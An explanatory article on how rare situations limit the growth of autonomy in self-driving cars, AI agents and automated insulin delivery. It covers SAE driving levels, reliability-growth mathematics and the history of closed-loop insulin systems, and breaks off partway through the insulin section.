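# How far autonomy can go when rare situations never run out: insulin delivery, aircraft, cars and AI agents

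## Stages of autonomy and the long tail of rare situations

In engineering, autonomy is how much of a task a system does without a person acting, watching or standing by. Aircraft autopilots, insulin pumps, driverless taxis and AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks on a computer) all have some autonomy. Their makers have rarely automated a whole task at once, in large part because of rare situations.

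Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, compares two stop signs in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. One is on a pole fixed in the ground, with a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole. A car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and drive on. The other is on a loose pole held by a road worker, and the car should stop and wait until the worker flips the sign to "slow". Any good training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. The difference is whether the pole is fixed in the ground or held in someone's hands, and the other clues are unreliable because the worker may not be wearing a high-visibility jacket, the roadworks may be round a corner, and a detailed map may be wrong or missing.

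Nobody can list all such scenes in advance, so engineers grant autonomy in stages. At each stage a person keeps the duties the system cannot yet perform reliably enough, and the record from that stage helps the developer decide whether to hand over another duty. Stages also make the person's job clear, since someone in the driver's seat has to know whether to watch the road, wait for an alarm or go to sleep.

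### The driving levels

SAE International, an association of engineers, defines the best-known stages of autonomy in its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE first issued the standard in 2014, taking most of the scheme from the German Federal Highway Research Institute and adding a top level.

| Level and official name | Who drives | Who copes when the system cannot | Where it works |
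|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | The person | The person | Does not apply |
| 1, Driver Assistance | The system steers or controls speed; the person does the rest and supervises | The person | Limited conditions |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | The system steers and controls speed; the person watches the road and supervises | The person | Limited conditions |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | The system | A person who must take over on request | Limited conditions |
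| 4, High Driving Automation | The system | The system | Limited conditions |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | The system | The system | Wherever a typical human driver could manage |

The steps between levels of driving automation are uneven. Between Levels 2 and 3 the person stops watching the road, and between Levels 3 and 4 the person stops being necessary for safety. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide from Newly Possible, marks the second change by distinguishing trips where you must drive when prompted "in order to maintain safety" from trips where you must do so only "in order to reach your destination". A Level 4 motorway feature may ask its user to take the wheel at the exit, but if the user is asleep, the car brings itself to a safe stop and the trip ends early.

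The last column of the table gives each system's operational design domain, or operating domain for short, which is the set of places and conditions its makers designed it to work in. The short form also covers the limits on devices such as insulin pumps, which regulators approve for particular users and conditions. SAE International's *J3016* (2018), the previous edition, which has the same six levels, gives some narrow examples for vehicles. One is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour, and another is a truck that carries parts by day along a prescribed route from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Even Level 5 has limits, since a Level 5 car may pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm that a human couldn't drive through either.

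A level therefore means little without its domain. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind physical barriers that keep nearly everything else out. A Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather has a far harder job, despite its lower level. SAE International warns against reading the numbers as a ranking or as an order of deployment, but people still do. The US road safety regulator, for example, wrote on an archived page, *Automated Vehicles for Safety*, that self-driving vehicles would reach American roads "by progressing through six levels" in the coming years. Developers can raise the level within a small domain or widen the domain at a low level, and they meet different rare situations depending on which they choose.

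The third column of the table shows the fallback, meaning the safe stop, handover or call for help that happens when the system cannot cope. When a Level 3 feature driving in a motorway traffic jam comes upon a crash scene, it alerts the person and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the person then steers round the wreck. A Level 4 car whose equipment fails in a city centre has to manage by itself, so it switches on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help. SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate abilities, and a system can be good at one and poor at the other. Fallback is also easier in some tasks than in others, since a car can usually stop but an aircraft at cruising height cannot.

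A fallback helps only if something triggers it. A sensor fault is easy to detect, but misreading the road worker's stop sign is harder to detect, because a car that has classified the sign as an ordinary one registers no error and drives on. Koopman considers this a large unsolved problem, since machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in the cases their training missed.

### Autonomy and capability

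SAE International describes its levels as "assigned, rather than measured". A level reflects what the manufacturer intends a feature to do, not how well the feature does it. A feature designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 even after it meets a road it cannot handle, and a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 while a test driver sits behind the wheel.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make the same separation between autonomy and capability for software. They define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers design it to operate without user involvement, and they argue that developers choose this amount. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy, and a weak one can have a great deal if it does simple calculations in the background all day with nobody checking. Their five levels are defined by the user's role: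 operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

To show that the choice is real, Feng and colleagues imagine an agent whose model, tools and task stay the same while the user's role changes. The task is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the user is an operator, the user plans the research and opens the browser, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. When the user is a consultant, the agent draws up the plan, does the reading and asks the user for comments on its direction.

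Autonomy is not completely separate from capability. Feng and colleagues accept that capability may influence autonomy, and a developer who gives an unreliable agent a lot of autonomy will soon get complaints from customers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the SAE ladder to AI agents, with levels from "no autonomy" to "full autonomy", but they treat autonomy as a capacity to act without external direction. They too distinguish it from other properties, including an agent's power to change its surroundings and the complexity of the goals it can pursue.

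The design view is more useful for the question of rare situations because it guards against inferring what a technology could do from the level of autonomy it has reached. If a machine has stayed at the same level for thirty years, rare situations may have defeated it, but a regulator may also have refused permission, the manufacturer may have feared lawsuits, or the person on standby may have cost too little to be worth removing. Companies also sometimes grant more autonomy than their systems' reliability justifies. Failure rates are therefore needed to judge what a technology could do, since its level shows only what people allowed.

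SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because it hides whether a vehicle depends on outside help. This objection applies to driverless taxis, which rely on remote human assistants to answer a vehicle's queries or guide it when its software is uncertain.

### The long tail

A long tail, or heavy tail, is a distribution in which a very large number of situations that are each rare together make up a share too big to ignore. The name comes from the shape of the graph, which has a few common situations bunched at one end and a long, thin strip of rare ones beyond them. On most accounts, driving has a long tail, as do medicine, office work and anything else affected by people or weather.

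Koopman compares fatal crashes to lottery grand prizes. Someone who studied the results of a million Powerball tickets would probably never see a grand prize, which goes to about one ticket in 292 million, and might conclude that none existed. Koopman estimates that driving one mile carries roughly the same chance of death as three tickets carry of winning the grand prize. The analogy doesn't capture the variety of rare events on the road. A lottery has one grand prize, which a statistician can add to the model by hand, but roads have an enormous number of different rare events, and dealing with one may not help with the next.

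Some rare situations involve an object or appearance that is new to the system. Koopman has seen stop signs at runway crossings on naval air stations that tell drivers to give way to jet fighters. His team also found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because nobody had trained it in rain or near construction sites. Gaps like these are fairly easy to understand and often easy to fill, for example by collecting pictures of people in yellow raincoats to train on.

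Other rare situations contain nothing new, and the two stop signs are an example. Another is the sign on a school bus, which means "stay stopped" when it is extended and nothing when it is folded back. A third is a pupil at a street corner with a stop sign printed on a T-shirt. Koopman once came upon a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. The dog looked odd, so he slowed down, and then saw that it was up on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he hadn't been able to see from his car. If he had driven between them, he would have caught the leash.

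Rare situations are so numerous because ordinary features can combine in so many ways. Twenty features that may each be present or absent give more than a million possible scenes. Most of these call for the same driving as similar scenes, which makes automated driving possible. But a few call for something quite different, and a list of the features doesn't show which ones.

The industry usually calls a rare situation an "edge case", but people use the term in conflicting ways. Tech Brew (2026) reports that many recent robotaxi mishaps, such as Waymo's trouble with school buses, do not count as edge cases because the situations are relatively common. Koopman counts anything under-represented in the training data, however often people meet it. By his definition, any mistake a car makes that isn't due to an equipment fault means it has met an edge case. This definition suits safety engineers,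 who must fix the fault either way, but it is less useful for judging how far autonomy can go, because it groups failures around everyday school buses with failures at a jet-fighter crossing. Better training on common scenes could remove the first kind of failure even if rare situations never ran out.

Engineers measure progress against the long tail in nines. Each added nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, for example from 99% to 99.9% success. Russell Ong, who leads product management at the data-labelling firm iMerit, told Tech Brew that many executives would be comfortable if the bar were 99.9%, but that traditional carmakers have learned "it's closer to 99.997%". A 99.9% success rate allows 100 failures in 100,000 attempts, while 99.997% allows 3, a difference of about one and a half nines.

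Any such percentage needs a unit. At 99.9% success per trip, a commuter who makes two trips a day would see a failure about every 500 days. At 99.9% per mile, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would see one about once a month. At 99.9% per decision, with one decision a second, a failure would come about every 17 minutes. A missed turning and a dead pedestrian also count equally as failures in the percentage. Koopman's rule is that risk matters more than frequency in life-critical systems, so a rare event with severe consequences still has to be addressed.

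### Cap, delay or conditional autonomy

Koopman thinks developers will probably not solve the long-tail training problem in the foreseeable future. For safety, he asks the more modest question of whether they can catch enough rare situations that people will tolerate the risk from the rest. A graph can show the possible answers, with experience in miles, doses or tasks on the horizontal axis and the failure rate on the vertical axis. Both scales are logarithmic, so each added nine of reliability is an equal step down. A horizontal line marks the failure rate that people will tolerate.

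Rare situations may cap autonomy by keeping the failure rate above what is tolerable, however much experience the system gains. The rate would fall quickly while developers fix the common problems, then level off. Koopman (2018) presented an early version of this idea to a NASA workshop as the "heavy tail testing ceiling". *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a blog post, raises the concern that with enough kinds of surprise in the world, driving until something fails, fixing it and driving on could never make a car safe enough. Repairs that fail would also make the rate level off. Koopman points out that retraining a car on a situation it got wrong does not always fix the fault. He is wary of systems in which one trained model does the whole job, because it can be hard to work out which data would correct a bad habit. A failure rate that levels off within tolerable limits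 does not cap autonomy; people fly, for example, even though aircraft still crash occasionally.

The alternative is a delay, in which the failure rate eventually reaches the tolerable level, but slowly. If every tenfold increase in experience only halves the failure rate, adding one nine of reliability, which means cutting the failure rate tenfold, takes about 2,000 times the experience. A company facing such slow progress might give up just as it would under a cap, though a better learning method could shorten the delay by making the failure rate fall faster with experience.

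Another answer is conditional autonomy, unaided work that is reliable enough only within a restricted operating domain or with a working fallback. (The term is broader than SAE's "Conditional Driving Automation", which is Level 3 alone; a Level 4 taxi that serves one city is conditional in this sense.) It is drawn as two curves, one above the line for the system working everywhere without help, and one below it for the same system inside its domain with its fallback in place. Koopman argues that, outside highly constrained conditions, today's robotaxis are not viable without remote assistants, which fits this picture. Conditional autonomy is compatible with both other answers, since it can be a stopgap during a delay or a permanent arrangement under a cap.

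It is hard to tell a cap from a slow delay using only the early part of the graph, because both curves bend once the easy failures are gone. Operators also change what they measure over time. If a taxi company expands into snowy cities, its failure rate can stay level even while its cars improve everywhere they already drove. A flat stretch is evidence of a cap only if the domain, the fallback and the definition of a failure stayed the same throughout.

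## How rare situations slow the growth of reliability

Suppose a self-driving car meets an unsafe surprise about once in a million miles, and its developer test-drives it for a billion miles, fixing every fault that comes up. How much safer the car becomes depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. Koopman (2018) compared two cases in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, the slides for his NASA workshop talk. With 100 equally common kinds, each comes up about ten times during the test, and with luck the developer fixes them all. With 100,000 equally common kinds, each comes up on average once in 100 billion miles, so the test reveals only about 1% of them. Fixing those thousand or so dangerous faults increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to about 1.01 million.

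This is the simplest form of the heavy-tail ceiling. The two cars start with the same failure rate and drive the same test miles, and differ only in how many kinds of surprise they can meet. Koopman made up the numbers to illustrate the point. On the next slide he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", since nobody had counted the kinds of surprise on real roads.

A developer can estimate from a test log which case applies. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) describes a method that Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma. It estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind as the share of events so far that were the only one of their kind. Koopman's billion miles produce about 1,000 surprises. With 100 kinds of surprise, almost none of the 1,000 would be the only one of its kind, and with 100,000 kinds about 990 would be. The method depends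 on someone noticing each surprise and deciding whether two of them are the same kind, which can be hard, as with the road worker's stop sign and the ordinary one.

### The unseen share

To work out the general case, number the kinds of situation 1, 2, 3 and so on from the most common down, and let pᵢ be the share of encounters that belong to kind i. The chance that n encounters have all missed kind i is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Multiplying this by pᵢ and adding up over all kinds gives the unseen share u, which is the chance that the next encounter is of a kind the system has never met:

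u(n) = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

If there are K equally common kinds, u is about e^(−n/K), which falls exponentially as n grows. For Koopman's 1,000 surprises, u is about 0.005% if there are 100 kinds and 99% if there are 100,000.

Some kinds of situation are probably more common than others. Their frequencies are usually assumed to follow a power law, or Zipf distribution, in which the probability pᵢ of the i-th most common kind is proportional to i^(−β) for some β greater than 1. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow such a law. A smaller β gives a heavier tail. At β = 2, the ten most common kinds account for 94% of encounters, and all kinds beyond the thousandth account for 0.06%. At β = 1.25, those shares are 52% and about 15%.

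The speed at which u falls follows in three steps:

1. After n encounters, the system has probably met every kind whose share is above 1/n and missed most of the kinds below it.
2. Under the power law, the share drops to 1/n at a rank r proportional to n^(1/β). The system has therefore met roughly the first r kinds.
3. The kinds beyond rank r together make up a share proportional to r^(−(β−1)). Substituting for r gives u proportional to n^(−(β−1)/β).

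At β = 2, the unseen share falls as the square root of experience, so adding one nine takes 100 times as much experience and adding two takes 10,000 times as much. At β = 1.25, it falls as the fifth root, and adding one nine takes 100,000 times as much. The earlier example, in which every tenfold increase in experience halves the failure rate, corresponds to a β of about 1.43. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls this kind of progress the "march of nines".

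Several researchers have reached the same exponent. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derived it for a program that stores every example in a table and fails on anything new. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, proves it again and reports that theorists of debugging, assembly and repair work had found it independently of the deep-learning researchers. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) also reports it for deep networks that learn to classify strings built by layers of grammatical rules, when some of the rules are much rarer than others. When the networks predicted the next symbol instead, rare rules affected their final error but not the exponent, and the error declined slowly because the networks picked up longer-range patterns gradually.

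It is risky to infer a curve's cause from its shape. Novikov shows that a mixture of fast and slow learners can produce the same power-law curve as a long tail of situations, and so can the fast and slow components of a network's training error. So a developer whose failure rate falls along a straight line on a logarithmic graph hasn't shown that rare situations are the cause.

### Learning from rare examples

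The derivation assumes that one encounter is enough to learn a situation. That is reasonable when engineers investigate a failure and write a fix, but a neural network may need many examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that the exponent is half as large, (β − 1)/(2β), for networks trained in the standard way.

They analyse a network with one hidden layer, trained by stochastic gradient descent, a method that adjusts the network slightly after each example or small batch. In their made-up data, 90% of examples are of one common type with two equally correct answers, and the training label is one of the two, chosen at random. Similarly, a driver might pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but a recording shows only one choice. The other 10% of examples are rare, each with a single correct answer, and their frequencies follow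 a power law.

A rare example with probability p appears about p·T times in T training steps, and each appearance pushes the network in the same direction. The common examples have random labels, so they push it at random, and their combined push grows in proportion to √T. This push is spread over the d dimensions of the input, so the part that interferes with any one rare example is about √(T/d). The network learns the rare example only when the steady push exceeds this interference, which takes about 1/(d·p²) steps. A system that can learn from a single example needs about 1/p steps.

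| β | Exponent if one encounter is enough | Experience for one more nine | Exponent in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's model | Experience for one more nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 100 times | 1/4 | 10,000 times |
| 1.5 | 1/3 | 1,000 times | 1/6 | 1 million times |
| 1.25 | 1/5 | 100,000 times | 1/10 | 10 billion times |

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua work for Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and automated-driving systems. They use the result to warn against relying on more data to improve end-to-end imitation learning, in which a single network learns to drive by copying recorded human driving. They then direct readers to Mobileye's own way around the problem. This commercial interest is a reason to check how much the result depends on its assumptions, though it doesn't make the algebra wrong.

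The slowdown comes from a particular training method applied to a particular mixture of data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the limit "information-theoretic", meaning that no method could learn faster from the same data, but in their own construction every rare example has one fixed answer, so Hutter's lookup table would learn it at first sight and keep the faster exponent. A developer can also change the mixture by training more heavily on rare cases, or can replay each one many times. The halved exponent applies only to examples rarer than about 1 in d, because a more common example takes longer to appear than the method then needs to learn it. The language model scaling results that they cite to support their small exponents measure how well a model predicts all text, common and rare, rather than how often it fails in rare situations.

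*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, by Liu and Feng, is named for the difficulty of learning from events so rare that most of the data contain almost no information about them. As a car gets safer, it also produces fewer dangerous moments to learn from. Liu and Feng prove that if ordinary driving contributes nothing on average to what a network needs to learn, including it multiplies the variance of the training signal by at least one over the frequency of the critical events. If one example in a million matters, the variance is at least a million times what it would be without the ordinary examples. The proof assumes that ordinary and critical examples produce adjustments of similar size, which they expect to hold mainly early in training. In perception for self-driving cars, they write, common objects often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods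 for rebalancing data can handle ratios of up to about a thousand.

The theorem suggests training only on the critical events, but someone has to identify them first. Liu and Feng say that how to identify them depends on the task and that there is no theory to guide it.

They also claim that the real problem is rarity, whether or not the distribution is long-tailed. That is true of the noise in training but not of the process of driving, failing and fixing, because Koopman's two cars meet surprises equally rarely and only one of them improves. In that process, the number of kinds of surprise matters at least as much as how often surprises occur.

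### A fixed list of faults

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) derived a more encouraging result for software in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*. If a program starts with N faults and its developers fix each one when it first causes a failure, its average failure rate after running for time T is at most N/(eT), where e is about 2.718. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002) restate the derivation in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*. A fault that causes failures at a rate λ goes undetected for time T with probability e^(−λT), so it adds λ·e^(−λT) to the expected failure rate after that. Frequent faults add little because the developers have probably found them, and very rare faults add little because they seldom cause failures. The contribution is largest at λ = 1/T, where it is 1/(eT), so N faults together add at most N/(eT).

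The bound is useful because it doesn't depend on how common each fault is, and nobody knows the failure rates of undiscovered faults. It also keeps falling as T grows, so a finite list of faults can only delay reliability. For Koopman's car with 100 kinds of surprise, the bound guarantees an average of no more than one surprise per 27 million miles after the billion-mile test. For the car with 100,000 kinds, the bound is still above the car's starting rate at that stage. It falls below that rate only after about 37 billion miles, and guarantees a tenfold improvement only after about 370 billion.

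How long it takes to drive 370 billion miles depends on the size of the fleet. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, considers 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Those cars would need nearly 17,000 years. But Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so six or seven weeks would be enough if every car in the country reported its surprises and received every fix.

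Bishop and Bloomfield's result assumes that fixing one fault doesn't affect the others, that faults don't overlap, that developers detect and correct every fault as soon as it causes a failure, and that the mix of inputs stays the same. They also relax the assumption of immediate correction. If a fault has to cause d failures before anyone fixes it, the bound becomes N·d/(eT), so with five failures per fix it takes five times as long to reach the same bound. The bound may also be too pessimistic, because faults rarely all have the worst-case failure rate. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they cite evidence that the failure rates of software faults follow a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and use it to derive a less pessimistic bound.

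An infinite list of situations doesn't cap reliability either, provided the mix of situations is fixed. Berend and Kontorovich point out that the unseen share still tends to zero as experience grows. They also prove that the decline can be arbitrarily slow. For any sequence of numbers that shrinks towards zero, however gradually, some distribution of situations keeps the unseen share above it at every step. With a fixed mix, then, Koopman's ceiling is a delay, though possibly a longer one than any company involved can fund.

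### The failure formula

The world keeps changing, which Koopman gives as one reason to doubt that developers will solve the long-tail training problem soon. A city may install a new kind of junction, electric scooters may appear on the pavements, or a contractor may invent a new temporary sign, and earlier driving, however extensive, won't have included them.

A simple formula, the failure formula, puts the pieces together:

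F = (u + ν) · g · (1 − h)

F is the chance that an encounter ends in failure because the situation was unfamiliar. An encounter can be a mile, a meal or an office task, as long as the unit stays the same. The unseen share u is the chance of meeting a kind of situation that existed all along but that the system hasn't met. The share ν (the Greek letter nu) is the chance of meeting a kind that a change in the world created too recently for the system to have learned it. The chance that the system fails in an unfamiliar situation is g, and h is the share of those failures that a fallback catches before they do harm.

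Suppose one encounter in a thousand is of an old but unmet kind (u = 10⁻³), one in ten thousand is of a newly created kind (ν = 10⁻⁴), the system gets half of these wrong (g = 0.5), and the fallback rescues nine failures out of ten (h = 0.9). The failure rate F is then 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.5 × 10⁻⁵, or about one failure in 18,000 encounters. If the system kept learning until u reached zero, F would level off at 10⁻⁴ × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 200,000. These illustrative values can be used to compare ways of improving the system.

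| Change, with everything else as before | Failure rate F |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 times the experience, at β = 2 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Unlimited experience | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| System fails on 5% of unfamiliar situations, not 50% | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fallback catches 99% of failures, not 90% | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| World changes a tenth as fast | 5.05 × 10⁻⁵ |

Unlimited experience improves the system only 11-fold, slightly more than one extra nine of reliability. Making the fallback miss one failure in a hundred instead of one in ten achieves almost as much. Slowing the rate at which the world changes, ν, has almost no effect at first because u is ten times as large. It matters only after the system has learned most of the old situations, when ν sets the minimum failure rate.

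The floor on the failure rate, ν · g · (1 − h), matters only if it is higher than the rate people will tolerate. A floor of one failure in 200,000 encounters is good enough if people accept one in 100,000. If they insist on one in a million, experience alone will never bring the system to that rate, and the developer has to improve g or h.

A larger fleet can also lower the floor by shortening the time needed to learn new situations. Suppose new kinds of situation appear steadily, and by the end of a year, those that appeared during it make up 0.5% of encounters. If the developer needs a week to collect examples of each kind and retrain, about one encounter in 10,000 at any moment involves a kind less than a week old, which is the value of ν in the example. Cutting the week to a day cuts ν sevenfold, while adding to the total of past experience doesn't change it.

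Retraining can also keep the share of unmastered situations from falling below a certain level. Novikov models a learner that sometimes forgets. If an encounter with an unmastered situation teaches the right response 90% of the time, and an encounter with a mastered one erases it 1% of the time, mastery levels off at 0.9/0.91, or about 98.9%, however long training lasts. A neural network that loses old skills when its developer trains it on new ones would behave like this, and a constant unmastered share of 1.1% would replace the falling u.

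The term g reflects how often a new situation causes a failure. Koopman gives the example of a system trained on dry and wet roads. It may well cope with a damp road by treating it as either, but a frozen or flooded road is unlike anything in its training data, so it has nothing to extrapolate from. People have a low g in many such cases. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive in under 100 hours, and they suggested in 2024 that models combining vision with language might narrow the gap with human drivers, because those models apply general knowledge to driving. The lookup table in Hutter's derivation has g = 1 because it fails on everything new, so the power law for u describes failures directly only for a system that cannot generalise at all.

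Developers can easily overestimate h, the share of all would-be failures that the fallback catches, because the total includes failures the system doesn't notice. Suppose human helpers resolve 99% of the calls they receive, but the system calls for help in only 60% of the cases where it is about to fail. Then h is about 0.59, not 0.99. To reach the 0.9 in the example, the system would have to call for help in about 91% of those cases.

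The formula omits mistakes in familiar situations and equipment failures, so the true failure rate is higher than F. Restricting the operating domain lowers both u and ν. A shuttle on a fenced track, for example, meets few kinds of situation, and its operator controls most of the changes. F therefore has to be calculated separately for each domain, and a value measured in one city may be of little help in estimating F for the next.

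### The burden of proof

A system can also be reliable enough before anyone can show that it is. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they match human drivers on deaths. In the United States, the human rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If the cars had exactly that rate, the chance of covering n miles without a death would be about e^(−1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × n), which falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. A fleet that drives that far without a death has shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no worse than the human one. A fleet of 100 test cars driving round the clock would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

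That is the minimum, since a single death along the way raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate close to the human one to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, because researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. Driving that far would take the same 100 cars 400 years. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously since 2009.

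*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares three estimates of the miles needed to show an improvement on human drivers. RAND's model requires 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement, Volvo's requires 5 billion to show 50%, and Mobileye's requires 30 billion to show 99.9%. The paper criticises all three for relying on the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated from the exact probability of seeing no failures.

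Less serious events are much easier to measure. Human drivers have 77 police-reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that a self-driving car matches them on injuries. But a low injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths, because the rare situations that kill people may not be the ones that cause most minor crashes.

Fixing faults makes it harder to prove that the software is reliable, because each fix changes the software and, strictly speaking, the miles driven before it are evidence about the old version. A developer can argue that most of the earlier evidence still applies after a small repair, but Bishop and Bloomfield had to assume this, and the assumption is hardest to defend when the fix consists of retraining one large network.

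Simulators and closed tracks provide test miles faster and more safely than public roads, but Koopman objects that both test only "things you have thought of". Simulators can also get the frequency of extreme behaviour badly wrong. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how far vehicles' acceleration departed from a model's predictions in recordings of people and automated systems driving in the United States, Europe and China. Many simulators assume these departures follow a normal distribution, but departures of more than five standard deviations were about 70,000 times as common in the recordings as that distribution implies. A power-law curve came within about 12% on average, and a traffic simulator built on it produced crash rates in line with real statistics. This is good evidence that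 extreme manoeuvres have a heavy tail, but the study measured the size of departures, not the number of kinds of situation, so it doesn't give a value of β for driving.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot establish how reliable self-driving cars are before they go on sale, and that some uncertainty will remain whatever methods developers use. They recommend regulations designed from the start to change as the technology does.

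## Insulin delivery: from pumps to systems that dose for meals unaided

People with type 1 diabetes eat all kinds of meals at irregular times. In 2016 companies began selling systems that adjusted insulin automatically, but for almost ten years users still had to announce their meals to get the best results. This was mostly because insulin from a pump acts too slowly to keep up with food, and less because meals vary so much.

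### The control problem

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. More than nine million people have the condition, and they need insulin for life. Too little insulin damages blood vessels over many years, and a complete lack can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, within hours. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low glucose, which can leave a person confused or unconscious. Treatment is commonly judged by time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The usual goal is more than 70%.

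*The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* (Lakshman, Boughton and Hovorka, 2023) describes the three parts of an automated system. A sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between the cells. An algorithm, running on the pump or a phone, calculates a new dose every 5 to 10 minutes, and the pump delivers it through a small tube under the skin. Some algorithms calculate the dose from how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been away and how fast it is changing. Others forecast glucose from recent readings and doses, allowing for insulin that has not yet acted, and choose the dose that gives the best forecast.

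Food raises glucose within minutes, but rapid-acting insulin infused under the skin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect and keeps working for hours afterward. Control-IQ, an algorithm from the pump maker Tandem, assumes that a dose stays active for five hours. The pump cannot remove insulin it has delivered, so if the algorithm has given too much, it can only stop giving more, and the user has to eat sugar.

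Suppose someone eats a plate of pasta at noon. If she doses at 11:45, the insulin is near full strength when most of the glucose enters her blood. If the system has to detect the meal from her glucose readings, it may not respond until 12:30, and the insulin will not reach full strength until 1:30 or later. A bigger dose would lower her glucose sooner, but some of it would still be active at 5:30, long after she had absorbed the pasta, and could push her glucose too low.

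Machines that worked directly on the blood avoided much of this problem decades ago. *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* (Anandhakrishnan and Hussain, 2024) traces the idea to Arnold Kadish, who in the early 1960s connected a continuous blood glucose monitor to two syringe pumps, one holding insulin and the other holding either glucose or glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. His machine was the size of an army backpack. The Biostator, on sale from 1977, used a computer to calculate how much insulin or sugar to put into a vein. It could raise or lower glucose and measure the result quickly, but it was so large and complicated that hardly anyone used it outside research. Moving the sensor and the insulin delivery to the skin made the machines wearable, but it also made glucose harder to control.

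### The 2009 roadmap

In 2009 the diabetes charity JDRF, now called Breakthrough T1D, backed a roadmap with six stages of automation. Ramchandani and Heptulla (2012) list all six in *New technologies for diabetes*.

| Stage | What the system does | First product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stops insulin for a time when glucose is low and the user does not respond to the alarm | MiniMed Paradigm Veo, 2009 |
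| 2 | Cuts insulin when it predicts low glucose | MiniMed 640G, 2015 |
| 3 | Also adds insulin when it predicts high glucose | None |
| 4 | Adjusts insulin day and night, while the user doses for meals (hybrid closed loop) | MiniMed 670G, 2016 |
| 5 | Does all the dosing, with insulin alone (fully closed loop) | CamAPS Liberty, 2026 |
| 6 | Does all the dosing, with insulin and other hormones | Mainly research systems |

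Companies automated withholding insulin well before they automated giving more, because mistakes in withholding it are less dangerous. If a faulty sensor makes the Veo suspend insulin, the suspension lasts two hours and the user's glucose drifts up. A pump that adds insulin because of a faulty reading may make the user's glucose fall dangerously low during sleep. Stage 3 systems improved overnight glucose in trials but never became products, because more capable hybrid systems soon followed.

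Hybrids took a long time to reach patients even after they worked. In 2000, European centres began the ADICOL project to develop one, and a 2008 trial was the first to show better overnight control than with a conventional pump, according to *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first commercial hybrid, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, on 28 September 2016. The approval at first covered only people aged 14 and over, according to *Study Design and Data Analysis of Artificial Pancreas Device Systems*.

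In the 670G's pivotal trial, meant to support approval, 124 people used the system for three months. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that time in range rose from 60% to 67% in adolescents and from 69% to 74% in adults, compared with their own earlier results. Such comparisons can overstate a device's benefit, since people who join a trial often look after themselves better. In a stricter test of Control-IQ, researchers randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 and over to the hybrid or to a pump with a sensor and no automation. After six months, time in range had risen from 61% to 71% with the hybrid and stayed at 59% without it. Ten percentage points is about two hours and 24 minutes a day.

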